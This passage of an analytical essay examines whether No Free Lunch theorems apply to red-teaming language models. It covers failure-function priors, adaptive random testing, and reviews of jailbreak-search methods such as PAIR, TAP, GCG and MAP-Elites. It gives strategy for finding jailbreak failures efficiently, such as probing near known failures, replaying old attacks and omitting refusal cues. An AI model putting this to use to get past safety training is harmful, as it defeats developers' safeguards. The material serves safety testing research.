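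The objection seems right. One of the 2,047 closed sets contains every function with exactly one failure, anywhere among the inputs, and a tester might well face that situation. A set also counts as not closed if a single function is missing. For 999,999 inputs with 99 failures, there are about 10⁴³⁸ functions. Leaving one out breaks the closure but changes every strategy's average by less than 10⁻⁴³⁰ tests.

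Igel and Toussaint give a better argument, based on the fact that inputs in real search spaces usually have neighbours, such as prompts that differ by one word. Rearranging a function's scores can change which scores fall on neighbouring inputs, so most restrictions that involve neighbours produce a set of functions that isn't closed under rearrangement. For example, suppose the judge scores responses from 1 to 10, and a limit on steepness rules out functions where changing one word of the prompt moves the score from 1 to 10. Any function that includes both scores has a rearrangement that puts them on neighbouring inputs, and the limit excludes that rearrangement.

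They make the same argument for the number of local optima, which are inputs that score better than all their neighbours. If strings of zeros and ones are neighbours when they differ in one position, up to half of all strings can be local optima. If the functions of interest always have fewer local optima than this maximum, the set isn't closed. In the row of three inputs, when A and C are the failures, both are local optima because their only neighbour is harmless. Ruling out that case leaves only the adjacent pairs, so the middle becomes the best place to start.

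Some sets aren't closed for more specific reasons. McDermott's example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a number of cities. On his map of six cities, the best tour has length 6 and the worst has length 32. Swapping two consecutive cities in the best tour gives six neighbouring tours, all of length 8. If the best and worst tours exchanged their lengths, a tour of length 32 would have six neighbours of length 8, which is impossible on any map. Each neighbour keeps four of the tour's six roads, so each of its roads appears in four neighbours. The neighbours' lengths would therefore add up to at least 4 × 32 = 128, but six tours of length 8 add up to only 48.

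Repeated tests break the closure too. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) treats a search that revisits inputs as a search without repeats on a larger space, where each revisited input has an extra copy. A copy must score the same as its original, and most rearrangements of the scores would violate this. The same applies to two differently worded prompts that always get the same score. A tester who knows of such a pair can skip one if the other turns out to be harmless.

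Streeter's argument is the most general because it doesn't rely on neighbours. Real objective functions run as programs of limited length. A short program can spread its scores evenly over the inputs, and those scores can be rearranged in far more ways than there are programs below any realistic length. The set of functions computable within that length therefore lacks some of the rearrangements, so it isn't closed under rearrangement. For 32-byte inputs and one-byte scores, this holds for any length limit between a few tens of bytes and about 9 × 10⁷⁷ bits. Streeter reaches the same conclusion for a prior that favours functions with short programs.

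These arguments make it very hard to believe that the failure functions of real systems form a closed set, or that a sensible prior over them is exactly block-uniform. Wolpert doesn't dispute this, but he answers that arguments for a non-uniform prior "do not, by themselves, establish anything whatsoever" about which search algorithm to use. Whitley and Watson illustrate the difficulty with hill-climbing and hill-descending. Every function that suits hill-climbing has a counterpart that suits hill-descending equally well and is probably structured too. McDermott suggests building such a counterpart by taking a function on which hill-climbing works and exchanging the scores of its best and worst inputs. The new function is almost as simple as the old one, but its best input now lies among the bad ones. The two functions don't form a closed set, yet he expects hill-climbing and hill-descending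 to tie over them.

Wolpert's theorem shows that strategies also tie on average over all possible priors. This is because every prior that favours one function is matched by another that favours a different function by the same amount, so the average of all priors is the uniform prior. For three inputs with two failures, averaging over all ways of dividing the probability among the placements gives each one a third. Someone who is certain that the failures follow a pattern, but has no idea which, therefore still expects to need 4/3 tests with every strategy.

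McDermott replies that real problems are not a random draw from all patterns. He lists properties that many of them seem to share and that common algorithms exploit, such as neighbours having more similar scores than random pairs do, or scores tending to improve closer to the optimum. He also argues that we should expect such properties in general, because every living thing depends on its surroundings being somewhat predictable. Observers could therefore have evolved only in a universe with exploitable regularities, and the problems they care about will tend to share those regularities.

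That is a reasonable case for expecting familiar methods to beat random search on most natural problems. It is less useful for choosing between those methods, since PAIR and TAP might both beat random search on every target and the argument would still give no reason to prefer one over the other. Failure functions are also not quite natural problems, because developers train target models to remove the failures they have found, often with the same familiar methods. The remaining failures are the ones those methods missed, and an argument about the regularity of the universe doesn't help locate them.

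## Whether language models meet the theorem's premises

Search strategies tie only if there are finitely many possible inputs and scores, no test repeats an earlier one, the search receives only scores, the performance measure depends only on the sequence of scores, and the prior is block-uniform. Nobody appears to have published work checking whether red-teaming meets these premises, so most of what follows is inferred from the theorems and from how the methods work.

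### Finite inputs and random outputs

A language model with a limited context window has a finite number of possible inputs. Kimi K3 has a context window of one million tokens, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). If its vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, there would be 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of full length. Long conversations and web pages that an agent reads have to fit into the same window, so they don't make the number of inputs infinite.

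Models sample their outputs, so f is random, but this alone doesn't make the theorem inapplicable. Wolpert notes that his results extend to random objective functions. Suppose every input has an elicitation probability, and the tester considers every arrangement of these probabilities among the inputs equally likely. Sampling makes each score less reliable, but whatever the results so far, all untested inputs have the same chance of producing a failure, so the tester has no reason to prefer one to another.

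Testing the same input twice escapes the theorem. Suppose one input in 1,000 fails on 30% of samples, roughly the repeat rate in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, and the others never fail. An untested input has a 0.03% chance of producing a failure. An input that has just failed has a 30% chance of failing again, so a tester who wants many harmful outputs should keep testing it. An input that has just given a harmless output has a 0.021% chance, so a tester still looking for a first failure should move on. Neither rule depends on where the failures are. Published success rates depend partly on the number of attempts allowed per goal.

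### Feedback beyond the score

GCG uses gradients, PAIR reads the target model's responses, and GPT-Red uses token probabilities. None of these methods is black-box search in the strict sense, because each uses information other than scores.

The theorem can still apply when a strategy uses responses or token probabilities. It allows scores to come from any finite set, so f could return the whole response, with the judge's verdict as part of the performance measure. PAIR is then a black-box search over functions that assign a response to every prompt, and its average performance over all such functions equals that of every other strategy. In most of these functions, the wording of one refusal is unrelated to how the target would answer the next prompt. Reading the refusals helps only if real models answer related prompts in related ways, which is very likely true but is a belief about the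 prior.

Gradients are harder to fit into the theorem this way because they let GCG roughly estimate the loss on prompts it hasn't tried. Shuffling the losses among the prompts would make the gradients inconsistent with them, so the set of possible loss and gradient combinations isn't closed under permutation. Counting only the tested prompts also understates how much information GCG has.

A tester with the weights could in principle compute f for any input, so f isn't really unknown. But Wolpert observes that people often act as if they didn't know a function even when they do, for example by using the same algorithm on every travelling salesman problem. Someone who runs GCG with the same settings on every open model does much the same, and still needs a reason to think those settings suit the models they are likely to test.

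### Costs, topics and penalties

The theorem measures search effort by the number of tests, but testers usually pay for tokens or computing time, and some tests cost far more than others. Suppose exactly one of two prompts produces a failure, and each is equally likely to be that prompt. Testing the short prompt costs $1, and testing the long one costs $10. Starting with the short prompt finds the failure for $1 half the time and $11 the other half, an average of $6. Starting with the long one costs $10.50 on average. Under any block-uniform prior, testing the cheapest inputs first minimises the expected cost of finding the first failure, because every untested input is equally likely to fail.

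Search strategies also stop being equal on average when the measure rewards variety. Suppose there are four prompts, two about fraud and two about weapons, and exactly two of them are failures, with all six placements equally likely. A tester can try two prompts. Testing both fraud prompts finds one failure on average, and so does testing one prompt from each topic. But if the measure is the number of topics in which the tester finds a failure, the first plan averages 5/6 and the second averages 1. Choosing two prompts at random averages 17/18. Quality-diversity search therefore has an advantage on this kind of measure even if the tester knows nothing about where the failures are.

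The strategies would tie again if the judge reported the topic of each harmful response and the measure counted those topics. But the average would then include all the functions in which a question about fraud produces instructions for building a weapon. The strategies also tie if the judge rates how harmful each response is, because the rating is just a finer score. But if the tester decides in advance that failures on some topics matter more, the tester should try those topics first.

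Some testers also subtract a penalty from the score, for instance when a prompt is long or hard to read. McDermott cites a result by Kimbrough and colleagues that the combined scores don't form a closed set if the raw scores come from one and the penalty is fixed in advance and takes at least two values. He also cites Corne and Knowles, who found that the tie between search methods can fail for measures that compare two searches directly. The number of failures that one method finds and another misses is such a measure, since it depends on which inputs each method tested.

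These exceptions give a tester good reason to prefer one order of testing, but only because the tester already knows the prices, topics and penalties. They don't help the tester find failures in fewer tests.

### What an attacker model already knows

An attacker built on a language model encodes a good deal of information about language and the kinds of requests that models refuse. This doesn't violate any premise, because the theorem covers every rule for choosing the next input, however much information went into the rule. McDermott quotes English's remark that "hammers contain information about the distribution of nail-driving problems". Similarly, the attacker's information acts as a prior over failure functions, and it helps only to the extent that the target's failures match that prior.

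Part of this prior is a preference for simple patterns. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, gave GPT-3 models number sequences generated by formulas that use addition, multiplication and integer division. The probability the models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller models did.

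*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports a related preference in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. When inferring a rule from examples in the prompt, the transformers consistently settled on the simplest one that was sufficient. They had been trained on tasks of graded complexity, so the result may not carry over to a general-purpose attacker model. If it does, an attacker that reads its record of failed prompts will favor a simple explanation of the failures and choose its next prompt accordingly. Whether this helps depends on whether the target's failures follow simple rules.

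### Counting the failure functions a model can have

The remaining premise concerns the failure functions. The following counting argument doesn't come from a published source, but it resembles Streeter's argument about programs of limited length.

A trillion parameters is a realistic size for a target model. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 1.1 trillion for Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. If each parameter is stored in 16 bits, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits and can be set in 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) ways. If the architecture and judge are fixed and the model always chooses its most likely next token, each setting produces one failure function, so models of this size can have at most that many different failure functions.

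Now suppose one of these functions has n failures among the 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. A closed set that contains it must also contain every other placement of n failures. Writing down one arbitrary 20-token prompt takes about 332 bits. A list of n prompts takes slightly less per prompt, because the order of the list doesn't matter, and specifying one placement takes at least

n × log₂(10¹⁰⁰/n) bits.

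This reaches 1.6 × 10¹³ bits when n is about 5.4 × 10¹⁰, or 54 billion. Beyond that number there are more placements than models, so some placements belong to no model of this size and the set isn't closed. (The count stops working again at the other extreme, when all but about 54 billion prompts are failures.)

In this space, 54 billion failures amount to only about one prompt in 2 × 10⁸⁹. Suppose a 17-token prompt is a failure and remains one with only one in 10,000 of the possible three-token additions. There are 10¹⁵ such additions, so this one prompt would account for 10¹¹ failures, more than the 54 billion. If one prompt in a billion were a failure, specifying which prompts are failures would take about 3 × 10⁹² bits.

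Letting the architecture vary hardly changes the count. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art vision model that fits in 280 characters of code. Even a megabyte of code would add only eight million bits to the 16 trillion in the weights.

The limit of 54 billion allows for every possible setting of the weights, including settings that training would never reach. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information trained models can hold. They trained transformers on random bit strings, which a model can only memorise, and added data until the models stored no more. The models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

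*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for another family of transformers. The limit would drop from 54 billion failures to about 12 billion at 3.6 bits per parameter, and to below three billion at 0.8. These figures are loose extrapolations, because Morris and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and memorising random strings is a different task from producing failures in arbitrary places.

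Longer prompts lower the limit much further. An arbitrary prompt that fills a million-token window takes 16.6 million bits to store, so the weights of a trillion-parameter model can hold fewer than a million such prompts.

The count does not rule out any placement of very rare failures, including one where someone has deliberately hidden them. Specifying ten failures among 10¹⁰⁰ prompts takes about 3,300 bits, and a model with 1.6 × 10¹³ bits has ample room for that.

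### Do trained networks favour simple functions?

Even for common failures, the lack of closure might make no practical difference. If the failure functions of real models were a random sample of all functions with n failures, the sample wouldn't be closed, but any two strategies chosen in advance would do almost equally well on it, because such a large sample would closely match the full set. With 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) functions in the sample, the two strategies' chances of finding a failure within a given budget would typically differ by about 2^(−8 × 10¹²). One strategy could do noticeably better only if the functions of real models differed systematically from a random sample.

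There is good evidence that the functions neural networks learn differ in this way. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied yes/no functions on the 128 possible seven-bit inputs. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ such functions. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. The probability of a function fell exponentially with its complexity, which they estimated with a compression-based measure.

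A block-uniform prior gives the same probability to all functions that output the same number of 1s. For example, the function that outputs 1 whenever the first bit is 1 does so for 64 of the 128 inputs. About 2.4 × 10³⁷ functions have that number of 1s, most of them without any visible pattern, and each would be equally likely. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, however, even a network whose bias toward simple functions they had deliberately weakened produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more often than the average function. They also trained networks on half of the inputs and tested them on the other half. The network with the weaker bias made significantly more mistakes when the correct function was simple, but both networks did badly when it was very complex.

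Language models seem to have a similar bias before training. Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences from versions of GPT-2 with random weights, and these were simpler on average than random sequences. In a smaller test with shorter sequences, trained versions of GPT-2 favored simple sequences even more strongly.

Training may strengthen the bias because it usually includes weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly. He proved that the minimum combined size of the weights such a network needs to compute a function is proportional to K/log₂K, where K is the length of the shortest program for the function. Shrinking the weights therefore favours functions with short programs, but only if training finds the best possible solution, which real training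 runs can't guarantee.

The meaning of "simple" is less clear for a failure function. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures simplicity by *sensitivity*, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. With 20-bit inputs, a function that copies one bit has a sensitivity of 1, a random function has about 10, and a function that checks whether the number of 1s is odd has 20. Earlier work had found that transformers tend to learn functions with low sensitivity. When Peters and colleagues trained transformers on inputs with randomly flipped bits, the transformers often learned a function that did nearly as well as possible on the noisy inputs but was wrong on clean ones. The paper attributes this to the same tendency toward low sensitivity.

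A preference for low sensitivity doesn't necessarily help a search that looks near known failures, because sensitivity is an average over all inputs and the preference does nothing to exclude isolated failures. A function with a single failure among the million or so 20-bit inputs has a sensitivity of about 0.00004, the lowest of any function that isn't constant.

Paren (2026) lists several other definitions of simplicity in *Sometimes less is more* and finds no consensus among researchers. He expects the definitions to agree in most practical cases, but they might disagree about a single isolated failure, because its sensitivity is minimal but a program for it has to specify the exact input.

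More data can also weaken the bias. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a trade-off between the length of a model's description and the number of bits needed to correct its predictions. The number of correction bits grows with the amount of data, so a complex rule that predicts better eventually saves more bits than its longer description adds. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, in which colour was an easy but unreliable clue to whether a digit was above or below five. As predicted, networks relied on colour when data was scarce and on the digit's shape when there was more. The same theory suggests that a model trained on only a few examples to refuse some type of request may learn to rely on a crude cue. Requests without the cue would then get through, and a tester who guessed it would quickly find many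 failures by leaving it out.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks or artificial tasks, and none of it measures the failure function of a deployed language model. Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish the learning problems they discuss from adversarial inputs on which a trained model fails. Still, a failure function combines a trained model with a judge, which is often also a trained model. It would be very surprising if such a function looked like a random draw from all functions with the same number of failures. So for failures that are at all common, it is implausible that all strategies perform equally well, and the difference is probably large enough to matter.

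None of this shows which strategy is best. McDermott cites an "almost no free lunch" theorem, under which, whenever a strategy beats random search on one function, random search beats that strategy on another function of similar complexity. McDermott's swap of the best and worst scores is easy to replicate with a language model. If a strategy quickly finds the only prompt that makes a target fail, a developer could add a few lines of code that swap the target's response to that prompt with its response to the prompt the strategy would try last. Specifying the two prompts takes only about 664 bits.

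When the theorem's condition doesn't hold, one search method may have a small advantage over another, which Igel and Toussaint call a "free appetizer" instead of a free lunch. To get more than that, a tester has to specify which simple patterns the failures follow. Most search methods assume that failures tend to lie near other failures.

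## When failures lie close together

Under the *similarity prior*, an input similar to a failure is more likely than average to be a failure. Suppose one input in 100 is a failure, but an input right next to a failure fails half the time. An input next to a harmless one must fail only about 0.5% of the time, because the two cases have to average out to 1%. Finding a failure is therefore a strong reason to test nearby inputs, and a harmless result is a mild reason to test elsewhere. After either result, the untested inputs no longer have equal chances of failing, so by Streeter's version of the condition the strategies don't all perform equally well.

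The similarity prior favours a search that spreads its tests out until it finds a failure and then tests nearby. How much this helps depends on whether the tester wants one failure or many.

### A hundred failures in a ring

In a ring of 10,000 inputs, each input has two neighbours. If 100 of the inputs are failures scattered at random, every strategy needs an average of 10,001/101 ≈ 99 tests to find the first failure and 50 × 10,001/101 ≈ 4,951 tests to find the fiftieth.

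Suppose the 100 failures form one unbroken run, and the tester knows its length but not its location. Testing every hundredth input takes at most 100 tests, and exactly one of those inputs lies in the run. Each is equally likely to be the one, so finding the first failure takes (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5 tests on average. The tester then moves along the ring from that failure, turning back to search the other side if the run ends too soon. Finding 49 more failures takes 49 tests, plus one wasted test about half the time, so reaching the fiftieth failure takes about 100 tests in total.

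Clustering makes the search for the first failure twice as fast, and the search for 50 failures about 50 times as fast. Nearly all of the fiftyfold gain comes from staying near the first failure. A tester who picks inputs at random until one fails, and only then moves along the run, finds the fiftieth failure within about 150 tests on average.

Staying close to a *harmless* input is a terrible idea, though. A tester who starts at an arbitrary point and always moves to the next input needs about 4,902 tests to find the run, or fifty times as many as random search. The same strategy is excellent if the failures are exactly 100 inputs apart, as the average numbers of tests to the first failure show:

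| Order of testing | One unbroken run | Exactly 100 apart | Scattered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hundredth input, then shift by one and repeat | 50.5 | 4,951 | 99 |
| Each input in turn | 4,902 | 50.5 | 99 |
| Random order | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Evenly spaced failures are as orderly as consecutive ones, and renumbering the inputs can turn one pattern into the other. The tester therefore cannot use the similarity prior to predict failures without first defining which inputs count as neighbours.

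The gains also shrink if the failures form several clusters. If there are ten runs of ten failures each in unrelated places, testing every tenth input in random order takes about 91 tests to find the first failure, hardly fewer than random search. Collecting 50 failures takes about 500 tests, still only a tenth as many as random search.

### Failure patterns in ordinary software

Software testers have studied this prior for decades. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a faulty program by its *failure rate*, n/N, and its *failure pattern*, which is where the failures lie. Only beliefs about the failure pattern can give a reason to prefer one strategy over another.

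Failure patterns are usually classified as block, strip or point. Suppose a shop's website should give a discount from the age of 65, but a programmer typed 67. The price is wrong for every customer aged 65 or 66, whatever they buy. On a chart of age against purchase value, these failures form a strip. If the discount applied only to purchases between $50 and $100, they would form a compact block. An error that appeared only when the price in cents was a multiple of 4,096 would produce separate points.

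*Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) reviews the evidence that failures usually form blocks or strips. White and Cohen found in 1980 that errors in a program's decision conditions, like the wrong age above, often produce connected regions of failures. In 1993 Bishop examined faults in control functions for nuclear reactors and found that virtually all of them produced such regions. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to numerical programs, where nearby inputs tend to go through similar computations.

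*Adaptive random testing* exploits such regions by spreading the tests out. In its original form, it draws a few candidate inputs at random and tests the one whose nearest already-tested input is farthest away. Chen and colleagues report a trial on 12 numerical programs with planted errors. In most cases, the method needed 30–50% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure. Researchers have tried other ways of spreading tests out, such as drawing exclusion zones around old tests, but the best improvements have stayed at around 50%.

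Chen and Merkel explained this ceiling in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008). They proved that a tester who knows the failure region's size, shape and orientation, but not its location, still needs on average at least half as many tests to find the first failure as random testing with repeats. In the ring, the run could start at any of 10,000 places, and each test covers at most 100 of them, so the chance of having found a failure after t tests is at most t/100. The average therefore can't fall below 50.5 tests, compared with 100 for random testing with repeats. According to Chen and colleagues, the bound also holds for several regions, and any larger improvement must come from information about where the failures are.

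If an attacker model correctly predicts that failures are more common among prompts framed as fiction, that prediction gives information about where failures lie, and the bound doesn't limit how much this can help. A tester looking for a first failure should probably put more effort into such predictions than into spacing the tests evenly.

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness*, doubted that even the factor of two was worth having. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs they had seeded with faults, and found adaptive random testing "highly inefficient even on trivial problems" once they counted the time spent calculating distances. On one standard example, random testing found failures within milliseconds, while the adaptive method took prohibitively long. With a small, fixed number of tests, the adaptive method was only slightly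 more likely to find a failure. They also criticised earlier studies for relying on simulations or programs with "unreasonably high failure rates".

The failure rate matters because rarer failures take more tests to find, and each candidate has to be compared with every earlier test. With ten candidates per test, a search of 50 tests makes about 12,000 comparisons, while a search of 500,000 tests makes more than a trillion. If one input in a million fails, random testing needs a million tests on average to find a failure. Even a method that halves this number makes about 2.5 million comparisons for every test it saves.

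One of the papers they criticised came from Bertrand Meyer's group, and Meyer replied in *Testing insights* (2011). His group's version of the method had needed fewer tests than random testing but took 1.6 times as long to find the first fault. Meyer pointed out that the paper had reported this openly, but he agreed that testers should care about time more than the number of tests. He objected to the use of artificial faults, which may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. That is a fair complaint about the shapes of the failure regions, but it doesn't affect the point about time.

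The method is more practical for language models, because a single test can take seconds and cost money, while calculating a distance takes a tiny fraction of that. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) makes this argument for using the method on prompts. It works well when failures are fairly common, but when they are extremely rare, the number of comparisons becomes a problem again unless the tester finds a shortcut.

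### Choosing a distance between prompts

Chen and colleagues say that a distance should estimate how likely two inputs are to fail together. If the distance between every pair of inputs were zero, their method would be a slower form of random testing.

The distance between two numbers is obvious, but the distance between two prompts can be measured in several ways. *Edit distance* counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a princess?" differ by only one word, but the first is about stopping a program and the second is about murder. Translating a question into Portuguese changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. Testers can measure closeness in meaning by having a model convert each prompt into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and comparing the lists. They can also sort prompts into categories, such as topic or style.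 For inputs that aren't numbers, Chen and colleagues suggest counting the categories in which two inputs differ. The grid of risk categories and attack styles in *Rainbow Teaming* relies on a similar idea.

Yoon and colleagues tested how much the choice matters. They took 46 prompt templates for tasks such as arithmetic and logical reasoning, and counted a wrong answer from GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini as a failure. Their method picked tests far from those the model had already passed. Unlike standard adaptive random testing, it ignored distance from failed tests, so that the search could stay near failures it had found. They scored each order of testing from 0 to 100, with higher scores for finding failures earlier and about 50 for a random order.

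A distance based on how well two texts compress together raised the score by about 7 points on average, with results ranging from a gain of 34 points on a navigation task to a loss of 14 on one of the logic tasks. On a task about the order of adjectives, the compression distance scored 65, random order 49, and a distance based on meaning only 37. The low score for the distance based on meaning makes sense, because two sentences with the same adjectives in a different order mean nearly the same thing, but one is right and the other is wrong. Someone who had tried only that distance might have concluded that failures on this task don't cluster.

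*SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts automatically, measures clustering by comparing the scores of many pairs of prompts and estimating how quickly the similarity in score fades as the prompts move apart in meaning. The similarity extended about 3.6 times as far on one task as on the two others. These scores measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, and each estimate used fewer than 100 prompts, all of which had ranked among the best at some point. A red-teamer could run the same calculation on a log of past tests, but a log from a search that favoured certain areas would distort the estimate.

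### Searching near a hit

There are proofs that searching near a good input helps when scores are graded. Jiang and Chen (2011), in *Free lunches on the discrete Lipschitz class*, studied functions where the scores of neighbouring inputs differ by at most K. Their search picks inputs at random until one scores above a threshold. It then tests all the neighbours of that input, and the neighbours of any of those that also score above the threshold. If the threshold is at least K points above the lowest score the tester would accept, every neighbour the search tests will be good enough. Random search has no such guarantee, so the local search finds at least as many good inputs, on average, on every function of this kind.

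Jiang and Chen also generated 2,050 such functions at random, each on a line of 10,000 inputs. The best version of their search found the optimum after an average of 918 tests, compared with 4,972 for random search. The proof is not useful when the judge returns only yes or no, because with two scores a limit on steepness allows either every function or only the constant ones.

Local search needs more than similar neighbours to beat random search. If the current input scores 2 out of 10, its neighbours probably score about 2 as well, and a random input is more likely to be an improvement. *The Neighbours' Similar Fitness Property for Local Search*, by Mark Wallace and Aldeida Aleti (2020), adds the condition that inputs become rarer as scores approach the optimum. If both conditions hold and neighbourhoods aren't skewed toward worse scores, a neighbour of a sufficiently good input is more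 likely than a random input to be an improvement. Mark Wallace (2021) extends the argument from single steps to whole sequences in *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search*. The advice for graded scores is therefore similar to the advice for the ring, which is to search widely at first and stay close only after finding something good.

Some evidence suggests that this works on language models. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) used past results to choose which prompts to try next from an existing pool. With a limited number of queries, they found many more distinct failures than methods that ignored past results. This gain is hard to explain unless the result for one prompt carries some information about others.

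In *ToxSearch*, Shelar and Desell examined step size by evolving prompts to make Llama 3.1 8B produce toxic text, using 12 ways of altering a prompt. They concluded that small changes of wording gave the best return for a fixed budget, but their figures are less clear-cut. Replacing a word with its opposite produced a top-tier prompt in 6.3% of attempts. A much freer rewrite, for which the attacker model saw the ten most toxic prompts so far, did so in 8.3%, even though 44% of its attempts were invalid, often because the attacker refused to write them. Excluding invalid and duplicate prompts raises its rate to 15%. The freer rewrite was therefore limited mainly by the attacker's safety training, which is little evidence of where the target's failures lie.

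All 12 kinds of change also lowered toxicity on average, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 for most of the small edits. Selecting parents for their high scores should produce some decline, since part of a high score is luck. Shelar and Desell didn't compare the altered prompts with fresh ones, so their results don't show whether the neighbours of a toxic prompt are more dangerous than average.

### A map of failures

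In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tried to map the regions where language models fail. They argue that failures occur in extended regions rather than at isolated points, and that varied prompts within a region lead to similar failures. They call these regions "behavioral attraction basins".

One axis of their map runs from direct requests to highly metaphorical or hypothetical ones, and the other from prompts that claim no authority to prompts written as if by an administrator or expert. GPT-5-Mini rated every prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes, which placed it in a cell of a 25 × 25 grid. Two judge models scored the target's responses for ten kinds of harm, and the highest of these scores counted. A cell failed if any of its prompts scored above 0.5.

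Munshi and colleagues filled the grid with MAP-Elites, the quality-diversity algorithm that keeps the best input in each cell. They started from 100 prompts and altered stored prompts one at a time. Half of the alterations shifted a prompt along one of the two axes, and the rest were changes such as paraphrasing, combining two prompts or adding a short suffix. They compared this with four other methods on three target models, allowing each method 15,000 queries. The table shows how many of the filled cells failed, with the numbers of filled cells calculated from the percentages they report:

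| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 30 of 33 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 56 |
| GCG | 173 of 45 | 0 of 217 | not tested |
| TAP | 255 of 261 | 68 of 160 | 0 of 188 |
| PAIR | 291 of 384 | 73 of 395 | 0 of 366 |
| MAP-Elites | 370 of 394 | 146 of 227 | 0 of 452 |

At least one of the figures for GCG on Llama-3-8B must be wrong, since 173 cells can't fail if only 45 contain a prompt. Random search on GPT-5-Mini fills 56 cells in one of the paper's tables and 31 in another.

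On Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites found over 12 times as many failing cells as random search. Almost the entire gap comes from the number of cells filled, because 91% of the cells that random search filled were failures, compared with 94% for MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites is designed to fill cells, and half of its alterations moved prompts along the axes that define the cells. The other methods weren't trying to cover the grid. A measure that rewards variety favours MAP-Elites wherever the failures lie, so this result is not evidence of clustering.

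The nearly solid block of failing cells on the Llama-3-8B map isn't strong evidence either, because each cell shows only its worst prompt. MAP-Elites made an average of 38 queries per filled cell. Suppose 7% of prompts failed, with no relation to their position on the map. If the queries were evenly distributed, the share of cells with at least one failure would be

1 − 0.93³⁸ ≈ 94%,

the same as the share on the real map. A model that fails on scattered prompts everywhere would look like one huge basin.

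The results for GPT-OSS-20B are more informative. The failing cells were concentrated among fairly direct requests with low to moderate authority, and among prompts with the maximum authority. This suggests some clustering, although cells would also look worse if they had simply received more queries. Munshi and colleagues describe the pattern as fragmented, with small changes in a prompt's framing switching the model between high and low scores. If so, a search that stayed near a failure would often leave the failing region.

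PAIR filled 395 cells on this model and MAP-Elites filled 227, yet MAP-Elites found twice as many failing cells. MAP-Elites averaged 66 queries per filled cell and PAIR averaged 38, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference. If about 1.6% of prompts failed at random, 66 queries per cell would find failures in 64% of filled cells, which matches the MAP-Elites result, and 38 queries would find them in about 45%. PAIR found them in only 18%. MAP-Elites builds new prompts from the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, so its advantage may well come from searching near prompts that had already scored high. This is the comparison's best support for the similarity prior, but the two methods also alter prompts in different ways. The table gives no margin of error, and in smaller tests on Mistral Large 3 the number of failing cells averaged 146 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 77.

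The coordinates describe only how a prompt frames its request, not what it asks for, so neighbouring cells can hold prompts about fraud and self-harm. They also depend on the model that assigned them, GPT-5-Mini. If it tended to choose round numbers, some rows of the grid would receive far more prompts than others. This could produce some of the horizontal bands that Munshi and colleagues interpret as thresholds at which a target recognises authority.

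The tests on GPT-5-Mini give no information about clustering because no method made it fail. Its scores never exceeded 0.50, which Munshi and colleagues attribute to stronger alignment. That limit may partly reflect the scoring, since the judges' yes/no verdicts and confidence scores appear to count for half each. If so, a response that neither judge called unsafe could not score above 0.50.

A tester could check the similarity prior more directly, without a grid or a search. They would take a few hundred prompts that caused failures and a few hundred harmless prompts from the same source, make one small random change to each, and run every altered prompt several times. If the altered versions of the failing prompts cause failures more often than the altered harmless prompts do, the prior holds for that source and that kind of change. The size of the difference would also indicate how many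 extra tests to run near each failure.

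## When failures recur across models and tasks

The similarity prior draws on results from the target itself, so it gives little help until the search has found a failure. But testers usually know from the start what broke earlier models. Under the *recurrence prior*, whatever caused failures in earlier models, or in the same model on earlier tasks, is more likely than average to cause the next failure.

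Suppose one input in 10,000 makes a new model fail, and a tester has 50 attacks that broke its predecessor, each with a 10% chance of still working. Random search takes about 10,000 tests on average to find a failure. If the old attacks succeed or fail independently, replaying them takes about 10, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%. The risk of finding nothing is higher when the attacks have more in common. If all 50 are versions of a single trick that either still works or doesn't, the chance of finding a failure is only 10%, and after one unsuccessful test there is no point in trying the other 49.

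Replaying old attacks helps only if the exact same inputs cause failures again. A tester who keeps a library of attack types and rewrites them for each new task needs only the types to keep working. An attacker model trained on many targets may succeed even if every target has its own weaknesses, as long as similar ways of probing reveal them.

### Past wins and future targets

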